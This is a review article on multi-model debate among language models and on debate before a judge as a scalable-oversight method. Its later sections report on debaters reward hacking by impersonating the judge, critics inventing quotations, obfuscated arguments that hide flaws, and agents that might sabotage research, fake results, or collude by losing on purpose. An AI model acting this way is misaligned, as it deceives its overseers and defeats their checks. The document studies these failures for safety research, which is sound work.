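Models from different families differ in knowledge as well as biases, which makes all of these results harder to interpret. A group of four different small models, with 1 to 3 billion weights each, got worse during debate, so diversity alone wasn't enough. Of the models in the main mixed group, only Mistral Large also debated its own copies. The experiments were small, and Pecher did no significance tests. TruthfulQA is also especially hard for copies because its questions target common misconceptions, on which copies probably agree from the start.

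### Threshold, argument and information

Copies can also have different instructions. For example, suppose several copies have to decide whether a document supports the claim that a bridge opened in 1932.

Telling one copy to be strict raises its threshold, which is the amount of support a claim needs before the copy accepts it. The copy will reject more false claims, but also more true ones. This helps only if the copies were too lenient before.

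A different instruction might lead a copy to a new line of argument. If a document says in one place that a bridge opened two years after a flood, and in another that the flood was in 1930, a copy told to check all the dates may work out that the bridge opened in 1932, even if the other copies missed this. Once it explains its reasoning, the others can check it.

If the document gives no date at all, neither instruction will help. Somebody needs new information, such as a second document.

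Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested what assigning different roles contributes on this kind of task. Three copies of GPT-5.5 received the same claim and evidence and decided whether the evidence supported the claim. One was a skeptic who looked for contradictions and gaps, one an advocate who accepted paraphrase and direct inference, and one a domain expert who checked names, quantities and coverage. Each judged the claim alone, then once more after reading the others' arguments. A fixed rule combined their verdicts, usually by majority.

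Ji compared this panel with a single model on 1,950 examples from six question sets. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, overall, for claims that the evidence supported, and for claims that it did not.

| Question set | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (Wikipedia, subtle changes) | +8.5 | +18.0 | −1.1 |
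| Composed (four claims joined together) | +2.0 | +3.6 | +0.3 |
| RAGTruth (answers based on retrieved text) | +2.0 | −6.7 | +10.7 |
| HaluEval (answers to questions) | +0.5 | +2.4 | −1.3 |
| WiCE (Wikipedia) | −2.0 | −8.0 | +4.1 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | −4.4 | −7.1 | −1.7 |

Only the first two gains and the loss on SciFact are statistically reliable. On several datasets, the panel did better on one kind of claim and worse on the other, as it would if its threshold had moved. Ji concludes that discussion mainly recalibrates judgements the copies have already made.

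The single model was GPT-5 mini, however, so these differences can't show what the debate itself did, and Ji calls this the study's largest limitation. When a reasoning model took its place, the panel's 8.5-point lead on VitaminC became a deficit of 1.3 points. (The accuracies in that comparison don't match the panel's scores in the main one, so the panel may have changed as well.)

All three copies in the panel were the same model, and their arguments in the second round were usually very close in meaning to what the copies had written in the first. This suggests that the later arguments added little, but it doesn't prove it, because a decisive objection can reuse almost all the words of the argument it refutes. In one test on WiCE, copies that could read the earlier round were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% when Ji hid it from them, so the exchange may have helped, at least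 on that set.

The roles also produced less variety than their names suggest. The correlation between the advocate's errors and the domain expert's ranged from 0.67 to 0.93. The skeptic was more independent on some sets, and its errors had a correlation with the advocate's of 0.29 on WiCE but 0.98 on Composed. When the skeptic disagreed with the other two, they could outvote it. Its instructions gave it a veto, but the rule applied the veto only when no two copies agreed on a verdict.

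Better instructions might have brought out more useful differences. Ji used a program to revise the role prompts based on the panel's failures, then tested the original and seven alternatives on 120 new examples. The best version, which mainly changed the skeptic's instructions, raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%. The gain came from seven examples on which the original panel had declined to decide. Repeated runs of the original varied by about 3.3 points, and the gain was not significant after correcting for the number of alternatives.

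The panel got 49 of the 120 examples wrong under every version of the prompts. In 40 of them, it rejected a claim that the answer key marks as supported. Some of these probably came from the Composed set, where the panel had accepted fewer than 4% of the supported claims in the main experiment. The answer key may be wrong on a few examples, but on the rest the copies shared a blind spot that changing their roles did not remove.

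### Personas, methods and assigned sides

Another way to vary copies is to give them different personalities. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 100 personas, from a "meticulous analyst" to a Zen master who speaks in riddles. For each of their 23 models, they found the three personas whose internal representations in the model differed most and the three whose representations were most alike.

Even the most varied teams did worse than plain debate on some tasks, with significant losses of 2.1 to 4.4 points on school mathematics and common sense. Variety wasn't the cause, because three nearly identical personas lowered scores even more, by 4.3 points on school mathematics, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on common sense. Ferreira and colleagues think that playing any role uses capacity that a small model needs to answer the question.

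They also found that teams with more varied personas disagreed no more in their first answers than teams with similar ones. The copies wrote in different styles but reached much the same conclusions, so they provided little of the disagreement that the argumentative theory relies on. Giving the copies different temperatures didn't help either. Stronger models lost less from personas, and with the largest one, Llama 4 Scout, varied personas beat a vote using the same compute by 4 points on MMLU and 2 on common sense. That result comes from only one model and 100 questions per task, but it leaves open whether leading models can make better use of roles.

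Instructions can also tell each copy how to work instead of who to be. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared plain debate with two other versions. In the first, one copy reasons step by step, another considers the general principle first, and a third writes a program. The second assigns sides, so one copy argues for an answer and another must oppose it. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of text questions.

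| | Single answer | Vote of five | Plain debate | Assigned methods | Assigned sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 51.0 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |
| InternLM3-8B | 60.3 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 59.6 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 55.4 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 64.8 | 63.6 |

Debate with assigned sides and debate with assigned methods both did worse than a single answer with all four models. Assigned sides did the most harm, though much less with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen than with the 7-billion one. Assigning methods may hurt because some copies have to use a method that suits the question poorly. On questions about images, however, assigned methods slightly beat plain debate with all five models tested. Li and colleagues suggest that an image contains more for the copies to notice separately, so a copy using a different method can catch a detail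 the others missed.

They also examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65, the models had reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17, the right answer came up but was not chosen at the end.

In theory, assigning sides can help when a question lists its possible answers. A program can tell a different copy to defend each answer, so the right one is defended even if every copy would have chosen the same wrong one. Among people, appointed dissenters helped less than sincere ones, though this may not hold for language models.

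Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024), in *Let's Argue Both Sides*, tried this with a single model, citing Mercier and Sperber as part of their motivation. The model wrote arguments for and against every option and then ranked them. In another version, it wrote down what would have to be true for each option to be right. With nine older models and nine tasks, at least one version beat both a direct answer and ordinary step-by-step reasoning in 38 of 81 combinations. The best results came on a task about recognising good arguments. On common-sense questions, Llama 3 70B fell from 80% with step-by-step reasoning to 75% when it argued both sides. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suggest that a capable model can talk itself out of a right answer by making a case for a wrong one. Assigning sides ensures that someone argues for the right answer, but the model still has to recognise the better argument.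 (Debates with assigned sides can also take place before a separate judge, which raises different questions.)

### Varying one model from the inside

Instructions affect a model only through its prompt. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, instead alter the model's internal calculations. They want to correct a model's tendency to accept whatever a question presupposes. For example, a model asked which health risks science has proven MSG to cause may list some, although the scientific consensus is that MSG is safe. Kim and Torr call this tendency confirmation bias, but it differs from the one Mercier describes, which is to argue for one's own view.

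As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Kim and Torr took pairs of prompts that differed only in their slant, such as asking for evidence that supports or challenges a claim. The average difference between the activations for the two versions gives a direction that corresponds roughly to slant. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model answers pushes the answer toward one slant or the other.

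Using the multiples from −3 to 3 produces seven versions of the model, including the unaltered one. MoLaCE weights each version based on how closely the prompt's activations line up with the slant direction. It then averages the versions' probabilities for the next token using those weights, picks a token, and repeats. The versions never read or criticise one another, so this isn't really a debate.

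The table shows how many TruthfulQA questions each model answered correctly under all three of Kim and Torr's wordings, one neutral and two slanted in opposite directions.

| | One answer | Debate among copies | MoLaCE | MoLaCE and debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 20.8% | 0.2% | 23.0% | 15.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.9% | 12.1% | 59.1% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4.4% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 32.3% |

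Ordinary debate made all three models less consistent, which fits the idea that copies reading the same slanted question make the same mistake and then confirm it. MoLaCE helped all three, but adding debate to it helped only Llama. The exact sizes of these effects are doubtful. Nearly all the percentages for ordinary debate correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 99, so those debates probably covered only a small part of the full set of 817. Llama's single answers are also puzzling, because they were right on 43% to 52% of questions under each wording but right under all three wordings on only 4.4%. Even if its success on each wording were independent, that last figure should have been about 11%.

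MoLaCE raises something like a threshold for accepting a question's premise, but it doesn't give the model any information about MSG. If the model had learned that MSG was harmful, removing the slant from the question wouldn't correct that belief.

The method could still be used to make copies disagree. With Llama, at least one of the seven versions gave the right answer on about 70% of questions, compared with about 35% for the unaltered model. Seven attempts would do better than one anyway, so a fair comparison would need seven samples from the unaltered model. But if the altered versions find right answers that resampling doesn't, a debate among them would start with more useful disagreement. Kim and Torr mention giving each debater a different version, but in their experiments all the debaters use the same mixture.

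### Different evidence and tools

None of these methods gives a copy information that the others lack. In the experiments with job candidates, human groups gained from disagreement because it brought out facts that only some members had. Ji recommends trying something similar by giving copies different retrieved passages or tools, but presents this as a hypothesis and did not test it. Ferreira and colleagues also note that their experiments with personas leave open the effect of differences in tools and information.

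One of Pecher's questions shows why it could help to give one copy evidence that the others lack. It asks for the exact words that the Queen says to her mirror in Disney's 1937 film *Snow White*. The right answer is "Magic mirror on the wall", but many people remember "Mirror, mirror". The models could not settle this by reasoning, and they did not address each other's arguments. A copy that could look up the script could have shown the others the line, which would have given them a good reason to change their minds even if they had all remembered it wrongly.

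However, splitting up the evidence can make debate necessary when it otherwise might not be. Suppose a question depends on two documents, and copy A reads one while copy B reads the other. They may disagree at first and then reach the right answer together, but one copy that read both might have reached it without debate. An experiment on split evidence therefore needs to compare the group with a single copy that has all the evidence. Splitting is more promising when there is too much material for one copy to read carefully, or when the copies search for evidence independently and find different things.

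Tools have a clearer advantage because they can give a copy a result that is not in its weights. If one copy runs a calculation and another answers from memory, they may disagree for a reason that both can check. But a debate is only worth using if it does better than the simpler option of a single copy with the same tool.

### Mixed groups and their best members

Different models have learned partly different things, so mixing them might supply new information as well as new arguments. But they also share many mistakes, especially when they are accurate, and they usually differ in skill. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) shows the effect of that difference in skill. They ran two-round debates among three instances, chosen from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral 7B, and repeated each test on five samples of 100 questions. For each group, the table gives the accuracy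 of a vote on the first answers, then the accuracy after debate.

| | Common sense | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, single answer | 74.8 | 82.6 | 93.2 |
| Two GPT, one Llama | 74.8, 74.0 | 82.6, 81.0 | 93.6, 94.6 |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2, 64.4 | 65.0, 68.0 | 88.4, 92.8 |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4, 59.4 | 65.8, 58.8 | 90.2, 87.8 |
| One of each | 66.6, 65.4 | 57.8, 63.4 | 86.8, 90.2 |
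| Llama 3.1-8B, single answer | 57.0 | 55.6 | 76.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2, 50.2 | 51.8, 43.6 | 82.6, 75.8 |

Two further groups brought the total to 21 combinations of mixed group and task. Debate improved on the first vote in only six of them. It beat a single answer from the group's best member just once, by 1.4 points, when two copies of GPT-4o mini debated school mathematics with one Llama. In mathematics, the first vote of two Llamas and a Mistral scored 6 points above Llama alone, but debate erased the whole gain.

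Sometimes the stronger model did persuade the others. A group of one GPT-4o mini and two Llamas gained 4.4 points from debate in mathematics, but lost 1.8 on common sense, where an answer is harder to demonstrate. Laughlin's work on human groups would predict this pattern, but when two Mistrals replaced the Llamas, debate made the result worse on all three tasks. A model that can't follow a sound argument may not be persuaded by it, and can still put pressure on the model that made it.

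Wynn and colleagues found signs of such pressure. Instances changed from right answers to wrong ones more often than from wrong to right, and were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other instance in the group agreed with it. Promising the models a payoff for correct answers did not reduce these changes. But the debate prompt included an instruction to use the others' reasoning as "additional advice", so a more critical instruction might have worked better.

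Some reports of gains from mixing models don't compare the group with its best member. *ARMOR-MAD* (2026) describes a system that combines GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus, and starts a debate only if no two of them agree. The system had the highest accuracy on all four question sets, but its single-model competitors all used GPT-4o mini. The results therefore can't show whether the group did better than DeepSeek-V3 would have alone.

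*PACE* (2026) re-examines a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who sent each step of a debate at random to either GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1-70B. The mixture beat the average of the two models when each debated only its own copies in all four kinds of debate they tried, and it beat the better of the two in three. This is more encouraging, but the experiment did not compare these results with a vote among several answers.

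Li and colleagues compared mixed groups with groups of copies. In plain debate on text questions, the mixed group averaged 72.9%, the same as the best group of copies, while the worst group averaged 63.6%. They tested three forms of debate, each on text and on images, and mixing beat the best copies in only one of the six comparisons, debate with assigned sides on images. Still, matching the best group is useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which model is best.

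Training can also make instances of one model differ. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), the mixed group with the best average, 56.9%, consisted of five instances of Qwen3-4B, three with one kind of further training and two with another. A group that included two instances of an older, smaller Qwen model, and in which no model was trained for debate, averaged 52.4%. The first group may have done better because of its debate training or because it didn't include the weaker model, rather than because its members differed in training.

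Ferreira and colleagues made the fairest comparison, because they tested debate against voting by the same models. They formed 80 groups of three different models and compared three rounds of debate with a vote among nine answers, three from each model. Debate averaged 88.4% and voting 89.4%. Under both methods, groups of strong models did best and groups of weak models did worst. Combining more model families brought no extra benefit after controlling for skill.

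Mixing models did make debate better at correcting a group. Mixed groups overturned 63.7% of wrong first majorities, compared with the 42.9% that Ferreira and colleagues found for copies. In 19 combinations of group and knowledge task, debate among weak and middling models also beat a single answer from the group's best member by at least 10 points. But voting gained more in those cases, an average of 16.4 points compared with 13.5 for debate. The members knew different things, and the group could benefit from that just by counting their answers.

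Ferreira and colleagues found that debate significantly beat the vote in only one arrangement, by 2.8 points on MMLU. Each group in that arrangement had five debaters drawn from four models, with two copies of the weakest. A vote counts the weakest model twice, which leaves more errors for debate to correct. But they tested about 20 combinations of arrangement and task, so one result like this could easily be chance.

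## Debate between copies before a judge, as a method of AI oversight

In the debates described so far, the same models produced and evaluated the arguments, and copies were rather poor at evaluating. In another kind of debate, two copies try to persuade a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, instead of each other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose answers are too difficult for them to check alone, a problem researchers call scalable oversight.

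### How the game works

Two agents, Alice and Bob, see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which has said the most useful true things. That agent wins and the other loses, and the developer trains both to win.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of any of this but can follow each step. The debaters argue only about the point they expect to be decisive, rather than listing everything there is to say about the two places. After training, the system can answer questions without debating, because the purpose of the debates was to reward good answers.

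The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, both debaters do best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

In most later experiments, researchers assign the debaters opposite sides. In the original game, each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. But their rewards are always opposed and neither has to change its mind, so agreement doesn't end the search for mistakes, even though it would in a debate that aims at consensus. A debater gains by finding a flaw in its opponent's answer even if it would have given that answer itself. The reward thus gives debaters a motive to attack a shared conclusion, which the like-minded committee members in Mercier and Landemore's account lacked.

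Debate before a judge partly fits the argumentative theory. The debaters can be highly biased, because the judge who evaluates their arguments has no answer to defend. But Mercier thinks useful discussion requires common incentives, which these debaters lack. More therefore depends on the judge than on any single listener in an ordinary discussion.

### A lie and a shared mistake

Irving and colleagues give two reasons for using copies of one model as debaters. First, identical weights keep the debaters evenly matched. If one were much more capable, it could tell lies that the other couldn't refute. Second, copies have the same knowledge. The developer could also let each debater read the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which Irving and colleagues think would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

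One of their examples, about counting prime numbers, shows how Bob can expose a lie to a judge who knows much less. In a small version, Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, although she knows there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half with the false count. They repeat this until only one number is left.

| Range that Bob disputes | Alice's count | True count |
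|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and declares Bob the winner. The judge only had to check that Alice's counts added up and test one number. For the primes up to a trillion, the debate would need only about 40 halvings. Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With perfect play, a judge who can make only fairly quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class containing the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

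Suppose that both copies believe 91 is prime, which is an easy mistake to make. Alice answers 26 in good faith. Bob also counts 26, so although he still wants to win, he doesn't know which half to dispute. The judge could still easily divide 91 by 7, but neither copy draws attention to that number. Reading Alice's activations wouldn't help, because she isn't hiding anything. If the judge is a smaller model from the same family, it may also believe 91 is prime, in which case even a lucky challenge would fail.

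The opposed rewards may help if Bob carelessly accepted 91 without testing it, because the prospect of winning gives him a reason to check it by division. They can't help if he lacks the knowledge needed to see the error.

Irving and colleagues' own experiment tested only debates in which one player lied. A program trained to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels was right 59.4% of the time. Two players who could see the whole digit then debated by taking turns revealing pixels to this program, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The program sided with the player arguing for the right digit 88.9% of the time. Because one player always argued for the truth, the experiment did not test whether debate exposes mistakes that both players share.

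### People as judges

In early experiments with language, people argued over questions about short stories, and one or two turns of debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). That paper's own experiments used longer debates and judges who could ask questions but could not read any of the story, and debate did improve their accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges also became more accurate after a model was trained to debate against itself.

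Two studies from 2024 are usually cited. Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate with access to a text hidden from the judge, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave the judge the same information as the debaters, and found little benefit over asking the judge directly. Much of the gain in the hidden-text experiments may therefore have come from learning the text's contents. Disagreement helped the groups choosing among job candidates for a similar reason. The hidden-text experiments are also a poor test of mistakes the debaters share, because both debaters can consult the text.

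*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can change a judge's mind. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each copy defended an assigned statement in three turns of at most 100 words. Judges recruited online chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

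Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison called consultancy, a single copy argued for one of the statements and the judge could question it. Accuracy there fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. So people learned something from hearing both sides that they didn't learn from hearing one, as the argumentative theory would predict. But the debate percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 people out of 92, a sample so small that the final accuracy is not clearly better than chance.

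Combining the judges' verdicts worked better. Majority votes after the debate were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time. In another part of the study, groups of two to four judges discussed the debate, and their accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63%. This is disappointing for the theory, although the discussions lasted only three to ten minutes and the judges had little information beyond the debate itself.

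How the debaters present their arguments also affects people's verdicts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. They rewrote one side's arguments to add technical jargon, length, logical fallacies or an early framing that might anchor the judge. Among 369 people, who received a bonus for naming the real culprit, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong.

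The experimenters kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way, so rhetoric chosen at random would probably have less effect. But training a debater to win selects in much the same way, because it reinforces whatever persuades the judge. The Paris students who judged arguments so well read them without confident phrasing or tone of voice, both of which a debater trained to win has an incentive to add.

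### Models as judges

Having people judge every debate makes training slow and expensive, so developers would like to use weaker models as judges. Carro and colleagues found that the effect of debate varied widely among such judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. The larger models already knew most of the facts, so they had less to gain than the human judges.

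The study also put several model judges on a panel and let them discuss the debate. Some judges were instructed to start with the true general belief and others with the false one. On panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who had the right answer gave it up in 16.5% of cases, while those who had a wrong answer corrected it in only 8.6%. On panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of the panels of copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may not explain all of their advantage. And since the starting beliefs were assigned, some judges may have been following instructions rather than weighing the arguments.

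*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides the best evidence on when a copy's criticism helps a judge. One copy of a strong model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. Another copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker judge, usually from the same model family, then ruled on whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the judge heard only the first copy. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

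| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critics had the same weights as the solvers and still exposed some of the solvers' mistakes, so those mistakes can't have been blind spots in the strict sense.

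Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held only in the successful pairings: the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges checked much less once a critic joined in, and treated its objections as testimony to summarise. This roughly fits the argumentative theory, because an argument helps only a listener who evaluates it. With only five pairings, though, the two conditions are still a hypothesis.

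One critique produced nearly all of the gain, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. Mercier and Landemore's feedback loop, in which each side answers the other's objections, was apparently unnecessary here. The judge could test an objection directly, for example by working through an input on which the program allegedly failed.

### Training copies to debate

The 2018 proposal was about training, but most of these experiments used models with no debate training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, came much closer to the proposal. One Gemini model played both Alice, who solved difficult mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised the solutions. A weaker Gemini model judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

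When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to exploit the judge's errors (reward hacking). Before training was a third complete, about 90% of her solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and held up much better as training continued. Training with the actual answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training with the answers. This stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

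One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended on Alice losing, and by the end he rarely conceded. He pointed out steps she had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. Without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length. When the experimenters weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question.

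Letting Alice reply to Bob restored accuracy with the weakened judge almost to the level reached with the normal judge, though her replies hadn't helped when the judge was normal. Together with Elasky and colleagues' result, this suggests that rebuttals are most useful when the judge can't check the objections itself.

Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers, as a mild test of deliberate falsehood. After training, she was about as accurate as usual despite the instruction. This also happened without Bob, so the judge's rewards were enough to overcome the instruction. Debate still helped, because it left the judge more reliable after training. An instruction is also much easier to train away than a goal a model has acquired itself.

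In a further experiment, Bob trained with access to the right answers. He learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but he was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. This differs from a shared blind spot, where the debater, like the judge, wouldn't know the right answer.

Assigning sides would still make one copy argue for the right answer, but less persuasively if the copies all believe the wrong one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe.

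### Flaws that nobody can locate

Bob can know that Alice's claim is false and still be unable to find the error in her argument. For example, Alice might break a false claim into 100 supporting claims, only one of which is wrong, and finding that one would take more computation than either of them can manage. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and Alice can use one to avoid losing the ordinary game.

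In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Bob estimates the probability that each supporting claim is true, instead of finding the flaw. If one claim in 100 is false and nobody can tell which, he can reasonably give each a 99% probability. The method works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change when these probabilities are slightly wrong.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have since found simpler rules for the same class of problems. Suppose the judge will accept a statistical assumption if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it, and Alice says 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of catching her. If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single error could overturn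 her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let him win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

Bob doesn't need to know which papers are bad, or even suspect that any are, because in this example he could choose which ones to challenge at random. A debate of this kind could therefore uncover a mistake that both copies share, as long as the judge recognises the mistake when the debate reaches it. In the earlier example, random challenges would eventually reach 91. But this may take many debates. If the judge can't check a paper directly, Alice has to break that claim down too, and with a one in four chance at each of five levels, only about one debate in a thousand reaches a real flaw. The proof also assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct, so it doesn't cover mistakes that the judge shares.

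### The safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate. Most of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside a sealed data centre and might sabotage the work, for instance by faking results.

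The argument has four parts: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well; playing it well means giving correct answers nearly all the time; continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use; and the few remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. They define honesty as giving correct answers, so a sincere mistake shared by both debaters counts against the system just as a lie does.

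Several assumptions in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues concern errors that the participants share. Judges' random errors should average out over many debates, but systematic ones will not. The sketch therefore assumes that people make few systematic errors on the questions they judge, and that any model trained to imitate them adds few of its own. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. They suggest giving judges better tools and letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased, though a debater can block such a question only if it recognises the bias.

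Another assumption is that a short debate gives the same answer as a complete one, in which the debaters would explore every argument and counterargument and a judge would rule on each line. The complete debate is too large to run. If the copies shared a blind spot, the two debates would give different answers, because the complete debate would include a decisive objection that neither copy finds in the short one. Even the complete debate might give the wrong answer. Some correct judgments, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project will work, may be hard to defend by explicit argument, and a false claim may look sound if a term changes its meaning from one step to the next.

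Copies may share goals as well as mistakes, so a copy might lose on purpose to the agent it is supposed to expose. The sketch requires evidence that debaters are not withholding good counterarguments to keep training from reinforcing those arguments, and Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to obtain it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also notes that simple debate assumes the two sides really oppose each other.

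The sketch requires each of the agent's research papers to pass several separate debates before the company uses it. If each debate had an independent 20% chance of missing a flaw, five debates would all miss it only about once in 3,000 times. But if the flaw is a shared blind spot, all five will probably miss it. Buhl and colleagues raise a similar worry about sabotage spread over many tasks. They would reset the data centre after each task so that one run of the agent can't leave messages for the next, but they acknowledge that the runs might still coordinate without communicating, because they come from the same underlying system.
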